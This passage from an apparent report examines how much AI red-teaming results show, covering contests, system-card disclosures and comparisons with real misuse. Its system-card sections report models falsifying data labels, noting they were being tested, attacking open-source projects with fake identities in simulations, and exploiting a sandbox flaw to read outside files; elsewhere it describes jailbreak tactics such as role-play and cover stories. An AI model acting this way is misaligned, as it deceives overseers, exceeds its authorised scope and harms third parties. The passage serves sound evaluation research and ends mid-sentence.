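The format of a contest can exclude slow attacks. HackAPrompt players had to succeed with a single prompt, and attackers in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could plant text only once. Dziemian and colleagues say they therefore did not study attacks that escalate over several turns. The 2025 agent contest allowed longer conversations but awarded some prizes for speed. Someone who planned to win an agent's trust over several days would have done badly under any of these rules, so the lack of such attacks in the data is not evidence that they fail.

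### Levels and who reaches them

Levels affect which players attack which defences. In the Gandalf trial, players had to beat an undefended model and then a weakly defended one before they faced three stronger defences and then a combination of all three. On average, they solved between one and two of the six levels, depending on the model and the setting.

Only 3% to 6% of the players who reached the last level beat it. That rate probably overstates how well a typical player would do, because everyone who reached the last level had already solved the other five. Differences in success rates between levels therefore reflect both the strength of the defences and the skill of the players who reached them. Pfister and colleagues partly addressed this problem by randomising the order of the three middle levels.

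### What games do well

Public games and contests attract effort on a scale that is hard to match in any other way. More than a million people have played Gandalf and sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Together they have spent more than 25 years on it, or about 13 minutes each. At $15 an hour, that time would cost over $3 million. The 2025 agent contest paid about 10 cents in prizes per attempt and less than $3 per success, not counting the cost of running the models.

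Games also bring in people whom a company would be unlikely to hire. The 2023 DEF CON event included 220 community college students and others from groups that technology projects often leave out, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, told ITPro Today that public events capture more diverse perspectives than a typical professional red team. But opening a contest to everyone doesn't guarantee diverse participants. Quaye and colleagues estimate from website visits that 57.5% of Adversarial Nibbler's players were in North America and almost none were in Africa.

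Some of the best examples from these contests needed no technical knowledge. One Nibbler player asked for "a slightly stubbed toe, nothing gory" and got a bloody picture, because image generators often ignore words like "nothing". Other players used their knowledge of religious rules or local slang. Prompts like these are useful to a developer, even if no attacker would bother with them, because an ordinary user could easily write one by accident.

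Snap chose its 21 testers for their persistence and habit of breaking things, and did not require expertise in AI. Ilana Arbisser, the company's technical lead for AI safety, was surprised that many of them got past the filters despite knowing little about AI. This fits the idea that attack skill is easy to pick up, but the testers were selected from a large pool of security researchers and are not typical members of the public.

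### Randomising the rules

None of these contests randomly assigned players to different game features. Pfister and colleagues came close by randomising the defences, the model, the setting and the order of some levels, but everyone had the same kind of win condition, and nobody was assigned to play with or without a ranking. The two experiments on novelty pay varied which scores people saw, but they changed the pay at the same time.

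An experiment to separate these effects could recruit 2,000 people, about as many as entered the 2025 agent contest, and pay them all the same hourly wage. Players on a leaderboard influence one another, so the researchers would need to randomise whole groups instead of individuals. They could use 40 groups of 50 people, each with its own copy of the contest and no contact with the others. Half of the groups would see a ranking. Within each half, ten groups would have to produce a fixed phrase, and the other ten would have to produce a harmful reply that a judge accepts.

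Everyone would attack the same models on the same list of topics, with no limit on the number of turns. The researchers would record how players divided their attempts, how many clearly different methods succeeded and how long the attacks were. They would also test every group's successful methods on a new set of harmful requests. If a fixed phrase encourages tricks that work only on that phrase, methods from the groups given a fixed phrase should succeed less often on the new requests.

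To judge the ranking's effect, the most useful comparison would be the number of different successful methods per 1,000 attempts. A ranking that encourages repetition would lower this number, but so would one that only makes people play longer, since new ideas become harder to find. The researchers should therefore compare groups over their first 1,000 attempts as well as over the whole contest. They would also have to limit how many attempts each person could contribute to these figures, or a single enthusiast like the one in Adversarial Nibbler could decide a group's result.

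## Red-team reports from AI companies

When an AI company hires professionals to test a model, it sets the rules in private, whereas anyone can read the rules of a public contest. The company then publishes a summary of the results, usually in a *system card*, a document on tests and safeguards that accompanies a new model. Outsiders often have to judge the model's safety from that summary.

### How a company commissions a red team

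*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI sets up tests by outside experts. Its staff usually decide first what to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to be good at. The outside testers can then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading and biased pictures.

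The company therefore largely determines how effort is divided before any tester arrives. It also picks the testers, who may be academics, specialists in a field such as law or medicine, or firms that sell red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair compensation but give no rates. They also point out that testers with their own research or business interests gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early. Early access is thus a reward, and a tester who hopes for another invitation may be reluctant to annoy the company, though the paper offers no evidence of this.

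The version that testers receive also affects what they can find. Testing a model without safeguards shows its capabilities, but the results may be obsolete by the time of release. A version with most of its safeguards is closer to the product, but may lack the monitoring used to ban abusive users. Only the released system has all the safeguards and monitoring in place, and the public is already using it by then.

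Testers write up each find in a set format, with the prompt, the reply, a category and a severity rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the reply breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. The company controls the acceptance rate a in the formula for finds, as well as much of the effort share e. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. But the process can also pick up problems nobody had listed. For example, testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, and OpenAI built safeguards and tests for that.

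An organisation may also fail to act on what its red team finds. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed people in China who do or manage red teaming (15 according to the abstract, 17 according to the methods section). They conclude that organisational resistance and inertia make red teaming less effective, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users often go unnoticed until after release. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and only two worked for independent testing firms. The study is therefore better evidence that these obstacles exist than of how common they are at the companies whose system cards get the most attention.

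### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated its cybersecurity ability "Critical". With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests by the company and several outside groups. The table lists some of these tests.

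| Tester | Effort disclosed | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unnamed private firms | None | Feedback on which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| OpenAI's automated attackers | About 200,000 GPU-hours, a partial count | The model's written reasoning and the safeguard policies | New jailbreaks that gave help with cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Three days; 30,000 runs of one task | A near-final version, with its reasoning visible for two days | False data labels in 0.17% of 10,000 ordinary runs |
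| UK AI Security Institute | 999 runs in one comparison | A simulated internet | Attacks on forbidden targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 under stricter wording |
| Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks from earlier contests | A version with safeguards | An estimated 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts per scenario |
| SecureBio | None | A version with safeguards | Refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse |

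The four private firms come closest to a traditional red team. OpenAI asked them for jailbreaks that unlock behaviour its policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the task. It judges a jailbreak first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks and then by how much ability the model loses. The firms had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, so they knew its policies and could build on methods they had already tried.

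The account of the firms' work omits nearly everything a reader would need to calculate a hit rate. It doesn't give the firms' names, headcount, hours, pay, full instructions or number of attempts, or the number of jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria. The published result, that no jailbreak qualified, would be the same whether the firms submitted three weak attempts or 300 near misses.

The amount of automated testing is reported in GPU-hours, which don't show how many different ideas the attackers tried. A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised chip. Astra's 200,000 GPU-hours cover only the computing that Astra itself used in one part of the testing. For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of searching for universal jailbreaks. This doesn't show that Astra got less testing, because its figure is partial and the attackers had become more efficient.

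Apollo's results are easier to interpret because they include the number of runs. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm bad data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about 0.015% for runs like these.

But Astra may behave differently in real use. In 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned, Astra wrote that it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would produce the same low rates. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI deserves credit for including this judgement in the card.

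The UK institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation. In some runs, the model attacked open-source software projects outside the challenge, for instance by creating fake identities to get malicious code accepted. This happened in 12% of runs when the rules didn't mention internet access and in 0.4% when they prohibited it more explicitly. A company could truthfully report either rate, so readers need to see the wording of the task.

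Comparisons with older models can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. On a set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol safely refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. Automated attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models, which put Sol at a disadvantage because the test was built from its own model family's errors. OpenAI warns readers about this. It also took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, so the 97.3% is more convincing than the size of the improvement over Sol.

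### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports internal and external red teaming of their cyber safeguards. According to Puresource News, a bug bounty on Fable 5's safeguards logged over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak.

Reporting the total hours of testing is more useful than giving no number, but how useful depends on how testers divided the time. If ten people each spent 100 hours and all failed, the chance that an eleventh similar person would succeed in 100 hours could be as high as 26%, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three. If 1,000 people each spent one hour and all failed, the chance that another would succeed in an hour is below about 0.3% by that standard, but this is little evidence about whether someone who keeps trying for weeks would succeed.

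*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent groups had trouble testing Fable 5. When the safeguards flagged a request, the system passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so testers could not easily tell which model had answered, and a result reported for Fable 5 could actually measure Opus 4.8. The fallback rate was 100% on one programming benchmark, but Puresource News reported that at least 95% of sessions in ordinary use ran without any fallback.

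Anthropic has also reported an incident that it rated as low severity. In external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its *sandbox*, a closed environment for running code, to read files outside it. Readers can dispute the rating because Anthropic described what happened.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company considerable discretion over outside testing. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a model Google has since replaced, lists four areas of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. A clean result under that framework would have no bearing on problems such as stereotypes or the quality of everyday medical advice.

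An earlier Google release shows why it is hard to interpret a model card that doesn't mention outside testing. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out without a model card, despite Google's public promises to disclose its models' capabilities and risks. According to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google published a card on 16 April that did not mention external testing, then updated it on 28 April to mention "third party external testers" without giving details about them. Readers of the first version could easily have concluded that no outsider had tested the model.

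### From "nothing serious" to "low risk"

A red team's finding nothing serious shows that the risk is low only if five further claims are true. A company could support each claim with specific disclosures.

| What has to be true | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Testers tried the failures that matter | The instructions, and the number of attempts at each kind of failure |
| They would probably have found a serious failure | Headcount, skills, pay, hours and access, and whether testers can find a known weakness |
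| The report includes what they found | The success criterion, the number of rejected finds, and the testers' right to publish |
| They tested the system that people will use | The exact version, which safeguards were on, and any later changes |
| The remaining failures would do little harm | Tests of what the model can do without safeguards, and an estimate of who will attack it and how persistently |

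For the instructions alone, Feffer and colleagues' thirteen ways in which exercises differ would make a reasonable checklist.

The red-team findings in Astra's card depended heavily on what each team looked for. The four firms looked for ways people could get around the safeguards and found none that qualified. The UK institute looked at what the model does on its own initiative and found simulated attacks on third parties. Neither account is wrong, but someone who read only about the firms would be much more reassured than someone who read both.

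How likely testers were to find a serious failure matters just as much. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the system has a serious jailbreak, and that testers never report one that doesn't exist. If the testers had a 90% chance of finding a real one, a clean report lowers the reader's estimate to about 4%. If they had only a 30% chance, the estimate falls only to about 23%. The published result is the same in both cases, so the reader has to estimate the testers' chance of success from their time, skill and access.

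Astra's four firms had good access, but four is a small sample for predicting how another skilled team would do. If each firm had the same independent chance of finding a qualifying jailbreak, four failures would be compatible with a chance as high as 53%. The firms know OpenAI's safeguards better than most attackers, which makes their failure more reassuring than that figure suggests, but they may also share methods and habits, which would make it less reassuring.

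OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that gave help with cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. These jailbreaks would be good evidence of what the firms can miss if they met the same criteria and still worked while the firms were testing, but the card doesn't give enough information to confirm either point. A better check would be to leave a known weakness in a test version without telling the testers, then report how many of the firms found it. If three out of four did, finding no weaknesses in the real version would be stronger evidence that it had none.

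A company may disclose a result in one document and leave it out of another. The software security company Socket criticises OpenAI for this in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, but it left out the UK institute's findings, which appear in the system card. The omission matters because far more people read an announcement than a long technical document.

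Outside review can also expose problems in how a company interprets its results. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was unable to *scheme*, or deceive people in pursuit of its own goals. They raised new concerns that affected how far the argument applied. They also warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken an argument when developers write their own, which is a reason to have outsiders check the reasoning as well as the model.

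The version of a model that testers attack may differ from the one people use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' disclosures, reports, however, that Anthropic ran its final rounds of biological safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released.

Even an exact match may not last long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after Astra's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the new models and responded by adjusting what they refuse. He praises the company for reporting this plainly. Because of these regressions, the four firms' clean result on the older model can't be assumed to hold for its successor.

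Finally, a low chance of failure doesn't mean low risk if a failure would do great harm. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. The institute had turned off the cyber safeguards and warns that the results do not reflect the public version.

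The institute's test therefore measures what an attacker would gain from getting past the safeguards, while the private firms' test provides evidence about how hard that would be. If new safeguards cut the chance of a successful jailbreak to a third of what it was, but the new model made each success ten times as harmful, the expected harm would more than triple even though the red team found fewer jailbreaks.

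The published evidence on GPT-6 Astra supports the claim about access fairly well and partly supports the claim about coverage. It is weakest on whether the private testers would have found a serious jailbreak, because readers don't know how many people tried or for how long. "No qualifying jailbreak found" is therefore some evidence of strong safeguards, but not enough by itself to call the risk low.

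### What the company gains and loses

A company can have good reason to want its red team to succeed, because a failure found before release is usually cheaper to fix and causes no public embarrassment. When testers found that indirect descriptions could get past DALL-E's filters for sexual images, OpenAI strengthened the filters before deployment. The company also gave Astra's testers far more information than an ordinary attacker would have, which would be an odd choice if its main aim were a report with no failures.

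But testing also takes time and money. Suppose another week of testing has a 10% chance of catching a failure that would otherwise cost the company $50 million and the public $200 million. The testing would save $25 million on average, but only $5 million of that would go to the company. If the week's delay costs the company $10 million, it has a financial reason to release the model without the extra testing, and it can do so without hiding anything or wishing anyone harm.

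A company can also have an incentive to find failures without having one to publish them. It may search hard, fix what it finds and describe only some of it, because a long list of fixed problems may look worse than a competitor's short list. Astra's card is evidence that OpenAI doesn't hide every bad result, since it includes the UK institute's findings and reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The card also has a public change log, and six days after release OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. Still, readers can't tell from the bad results a company publishes how many others it left out.

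Companies have a good reason to keep some results private. Ahmad and colleagues point out that publishing a little-known jailbreak could help others misuse the model. In the same paper, they suggest what a company might disclose safely, including the versions tested, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples.

That list could also include the number of testers, their hours and pay, the number of attempts and the number of rejected finds. Publishing these wouldn't give attackers much help, because none of them reveals how to break anything. A breakdown of attempts by category is riskier to publish, because it might show attackers which categories nobody had tested. A company could give that breakdown to a government institute, which could publish its own judgement of whether the coverage was adequate.

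## Whether attacks resemble real misuse

A company that claims low risk on the basis of a clean red-team report assumes that its testers' attacks resemble, to some degree, what people will try on the released system. How close the resemblance must be depends on what the organisers want to measure, which may be the most common harms, the harms that do the most total damage, or the worst that a determined attacker could do.

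### Three targets

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model, 990 to run scams and 10 to break into computers. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Scams | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | 990 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 20% | 2% |
| Expected successes | 198 | 0.2 |
| Damage per success | $100 | $1 million |
| Expected damage | $19,800 | $200,000 |
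| Share of all damage | 9% | 91% |

A red team with 1,000 attempts could copy these frequencies by making 990 attempts at scams and 10 at break-ins. Its overall success rate would be close to the real one, 19.8%, but it would have only an 18% chance of seeing a successful break-in, so it would probably miss the failure that causes most of the damage.

Dividing the attempts in proportion to damage instead, with 90 for scams and 910 for break-ins, would produce about 18 successful attacks of each kind. That would give the developer plenty of break-ins to study, but the overall success rate would fall to 3.6%, which understates the chance that real misuse succeeds by a factor of more than five.

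Neither split measures the worst that a determined attacker could do. If a criminal group wants to break into a bank and its first request has a 2% chance of success, it will keep trying and learn from its failures. Testing for this takes long campaigns by skilled people, and a long campaign supplies less evidence than its number of prompts suggests. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial.

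### What people type into chatbots

Logs of ordinary use are the natural place to look for the most frequent harms. *WildChat* (2024) contains about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for letting researchers keep their chats. OpenAI's moderation tool classified 88.5% of the toxic messages from users as sexual.

No red-team dataset described so far is as lopsided as that, but the figure depends heavily on the tool. The tool had no category for fraud at the time, so a polite request for a scam email would not have counted as toxic. People who know that researchers are keeping their chats may also go elsewhere for help with crimes. Frequency is also a poor measure of damage here, since some of the sexual messages may have been requests for fiction that hurt nobody.

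Different services also attract different users. *WildChat* had a higher proportion of toxic content than the other collections its creators checked, including a 1,000-conversation sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large set of chatbot logs. A developer would learn little from either about how people misuse a coding assistant.

### Jailbreaks that people share

People who want to get past safeguards have often published their methods. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, websites and existing datasets, and on general ChatGPT forums it identified them by the posters' own labels, such as "Jailbreak". *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a site that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where people uploaded and voted on prompts and the most popular appeared first. These sources over-represent attacks that many strangers could reuse and that their inventors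 were willing to share. People who make money from a method have a good reason not to post it.

The JailbreakChat prompts were also templates, to which each user added a forbidden request. They therefore show how people got past the safeguards but not what they asked for.

Forum users and red teams seem to use similar methods. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that all but two of the prompts it examined relied on some kind of pretending. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-team challenge in which impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues (51%). Some real attackers do much the same. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a hacking group that told Gemini to act as a security expert and gave it a cover story about auditing a router.

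Part of this resemblance probably comes from copying. The professional testers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed collected methods from Twitter, and testers who learn from a public forum will produce attacks like those posted there, whether or not people who do harm use similar ones.

Some datasets copy public methods on purpose. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how WildJailbreak's creators had language models rewrite plainly harmful requests, using two to seven tactics per request that people had used in the wild. Filtering left 82,728 prompts. In the samples used by that study, these prompts averaged 142 tokens, compared with 18 for HarmBench, a popular set of harmful requests. Longer prompts with several tactics may well look more like real attacks. But the software chose the tactics at random, so the dataset doesn't preserve how often real attackers use each one or which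 they combine. The harms also still come from requests the creators supplied.

### Misuse in the news

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, used press reports to study what people do with AI systems' answers. They analysed 191 cases of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine in ten, people used an AI system's ordinary abilities without attacking the system. The most common tactic was to impersonate a real person.

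A case could involve several tactics, and the researchers counted each one under the goal it served, which gave 249 entries. Of these, 66 were attempts to sway public opinion, 51 were ways to make money and 45 were scams or fraud. Only three were cyberattacks and two involved hate. All 11 entries for prompt injection and all four for jailbreaking came from research. The researchers found just two real-world cases of people compromising AI systems, neither a typical criminal attack. One was a tool that lets artists sabotage models trained without permission on their pictures, and the other was a chatbot that someone had altered to remove its restrictions.

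Text was also less common than in most red teaming. Of the 258 times the researchers linked a tactic to a medium, 78 involved text, 86 images, 51 audio and 43 video. A red team that only types messages to a chatbot would miss most of the tactics that reached the news.

Press coverage is a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. Journalists are likely to report a fake recording of a president, but few will hear about a criminal who used a model to disguise some code. Counting cases also ignores their size. A case in which scammers impersonated an employee's colleagues on a video call and got $25 million counts the same as a copycat book on Amazon.

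Databases of AI incidents have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database held 869 incidents in January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Even if that is right, lower bounds don't show what share of all harm each kind makes up. If the press reports half of all political deepfakes but only one in a thousand scams, the ratio of deepfakes to scams in its reports will be 500 times too high.

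### What companies catch

AI companies can see misuse that never reaches the news. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group had AI agents monitor whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild any program those products caught. In another, a criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code.

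The report devotes about 40 pages to influence operations, 37 to cyber operations and four to scams and fraud. These page counts don't show how common each type of misuse is, because Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel, which an ordinary romance scam is not. Scams are more prominent in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Of its eight case-study headings, three concern scams and four concern covert influence operations.

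A company can choose only from the cases it has noticed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Suppose that 1,000 accounts are running scams and 100 are writing malware, and that monitoring catches 5% of the scammers and 50% of the malware writers. The company will ban 50 of each, so the two will look equally common in its records, even though there are ten times as many scammers.

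A larger dataset has the same problem. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and investigations. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware. This figure is useful for deciding which cyber abilities to test, but it can't show how common malware is among all misuse, because the dataset includes only accounts banned for cyber misuse.

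Investigators also can't tell undetected misuse from an absence of misuse. Anthropic's investigators found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have preferred other models, or the monitoring may have missed malicious activity.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine models with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same name describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos.

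### Requests that look harmless

The threat reports describe many requests that a red team would have no reason to record. Google writes in its May report that malicious users' most common use of language models, doing research and fixing technical problems, "mirrors that of standard users". In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) describes Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre's local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for, and wrote much of its published material themselves.

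A model that helps someone set up a research centre has not failed by any ordinary success criterion, so judges would have rejected the reply as a find if a red teamer had sent the same request. In the earlier formula, the acceptance rate for this kind of misuse is zero, so a red team's list of finds would not match real misuse even if its prompts matched perfectly. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) makes a related criticism of tests that focus on openly harmful requests, because people can divide a harmful task into parts that look innocent.

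Red teams could still study such misuse, but they would have to judge a whole operation instead of a single reply. They might ask how much faster a small team can run a convincing fake organisation with the model's help, and whether the company's monitoring detects the operation.

### Comparing the topics

The table sets two large red-team exercises beside the evidence on real use.

| Collection | Most common contents | What shaped the selection |
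|---|---|---|
| STAR, Google DeepMind's 2024 exercise | Bias, racism and hate: 51% of sampled conversations | Assignments from the organisers |
| DEF CON contest, 2023 | A hidden card number: 13% of conversations | A board of 21 challenges |
| *WildChat* | Sexual content: 88.5% of toxic user messages | The categories of a moderation tool |
| Marchal and colleagues | Swaying public opinion: 27% of entries | Press coverage |
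| Anthropic's banned accounts | Writing malware: 67% of accounts | Bans for cyber misuse only |
| OpenAI's February 2026 report | Covert influence: four of eight headings | Detection and the choice of cases |

These percentages have different denominators, so they can only be compared qualitatively. The comparison suggests that the two exercises put much more effort into offensive language and leaked secrets than one would expect from reports of misuse, where impersonation, scams and propaganda are prominent.

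Even that contrast is partly due to different definitions. Marchal and colleagues excluded biased replies that nobody had deliberately sought, which are among the failures STAR's organisers most wanted to find. Marchal and colleagues' low count for hate therefore doesn't show that the effort put into STAR was wasted.

Benchmarks and threat reports can also use similar labels for different kinds of misuse. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm among HarmBench's topics. A request for one false article and a campaign that runs a network of fake journalists could both be labeled "misinformation", but a model's refusal to write the article is weak evidence about the campaign.

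### Measuring the gap

A few recent studies have compared the text of attack prompts with that of real queries. Kaur compared HarmBench and a similar set, AdvBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. One method scored how much two prompts' distinctive words overlapped, and the other used embeddings to compare their meanings.

| Average similarity | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts in the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
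| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Prompts in the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent everyday use, which is unsurprising. Cooking questions would also be more similar to each other than to a mixture of everything people ask. When compared as whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks don't converge on what a deployed model will face. The result also makes it harder to say that either one is unusually far from ordinary use.

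Kaur could not compare benchmarks with real attacks, which is the comparison that matters more for misuse. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains mostly ordinary requests, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic. A benchmark could differ greatly from everyday chat but closely resemble what criminals type, as its creators presumably intended.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that the same two benchmarks rely heavily on phrases that make bad intent obvious, such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". Many prompts were also near copies of each other. At a strict similarity threshold, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another one. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school maths problems from another dataset.

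Repetition among prompts makes a clean result less informative. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a typical group of similar ones and ρ is how strongly correlated the results are within a group. If AdvBench's prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 (illustrative values from Kaur), the 520 prompts would give about as much information as 274 independent ones.

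When Golchin and Wetter rewrote AdvBench's requests to remove the telltale phrases, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. They changed more than a few words, so the rise isn't due to vocabulary alone. But it suggests that the low success rate on the original prompts was mainly due to models recognising blunt requests. Golchin and Wetter, who work for the data-labelling company Labelbox, also claim that real attackers rarely write so bluntly. This is plausible and fits the example of the hackers with the router story, but the study didn't measure how real attackers write.

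Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, gathered 2.2 million conversations from both red teaming and general use, including logs from the 2023 and 2024 DEF CON events. They analysed about 104,000 of them for properties such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations. The largest difference was in length. A randomly chosen successful jailbreak was longer than a normal conversation about 60% of the time.

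The study's main weakness is its definition of a jailbreak. Software counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5 for toxicity. This rule would count a user and a model swearing at each other as a jailbreak, but not a polite request that produced working malware. The study is therefore better evidence that toxic chats are simple than that real attacks are simple.

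In its comparison of collections, most pairs differed little, and the largest differences were between the two DEF CON events. A random message from one event would be longer than a random message from the other about 72% of the time. Both events drew on the same community, but the organisers had replaced a board of challenges with a requirement for statistical evidence. The models and software also changed, so the rules may not fully explain the differences. Still, two red-team datasets from one community can evidently differ more from each other than either does from ordinary chat.

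### Why red teams may not want to match

Many security specialists would say that a red team should not imitate the average criminal, because its job is to find possible attacks before they become common. The recent history of misuse supports them. Cyberattacks were three of the 249 entries in the count by Marchal and colleagues, so a red team that copied those proportions in early 2024 would have devoted 1.2% of its attempts to them.

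Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that by November 2025 attackers were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. In May 2026, Google described the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. That report also lists prompt injection among the methods of opportunistic criminals, whereas two years earlier Marchal and colleagues had found it only in research. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

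These sources select their cases differently, so comparing them doesn't reliably show a trend. But a switch from newspapers to company records can't easily explain all of the change, and the red teams that tried prompt injection early were right to do so.

Attackers also respond to defences. If a developer blocks the most common kind of misuse, some of the people behind it will try something else, so last year's data on how common each kind is will be out of date partly because the developer acted on it. For the most severe harms, waiting for data would be reckless, and testing whether a model would help with a biological attack is justified even without a record of such attacks.

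Red teaming can affect misuse as well as predict it. Creo and colleagues worry that ordinary users could copy sophisticated attacks that researchers publish. A published attack might then become common because a red team found it, and in later comparisons with real misuse, the red team would appear to have predicted the attack.

### When a mismatch matters

The argument for ignoring real frequencies holds if organisers use the results only to find and fix problems, but not if somebody treats them as an estimate of risk. Kaur observes that companies present their safety evaluations as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, and that regulators have begun to rely on these evaluations. An attack success rate used in that way has to be relevant to the requests the released model will get.

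Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, even a perfect test result says nothing about the harm rate in real use, because the model could fail on requests that are rare in the test and common in reality. A simple assumption would be that no kind of request is more than k times as common in real use as in the test. Then:

harm rate in real use ≤ k × harm rate in the test

If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful replies, the harm rate in the test is below about 0.57% with 95% confidence. If no kind of request is more than 10 times as common in real use as in the test, the rate in real use could still be as high as 5.7%. If people make a kind of request that the test leaves out, the test puts no upper bound on the rate in real use.

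Organisers can do better if they know the hit rate for each kind of failure. They can weight each hit rate h by that kind's share m of real misuse attempts:

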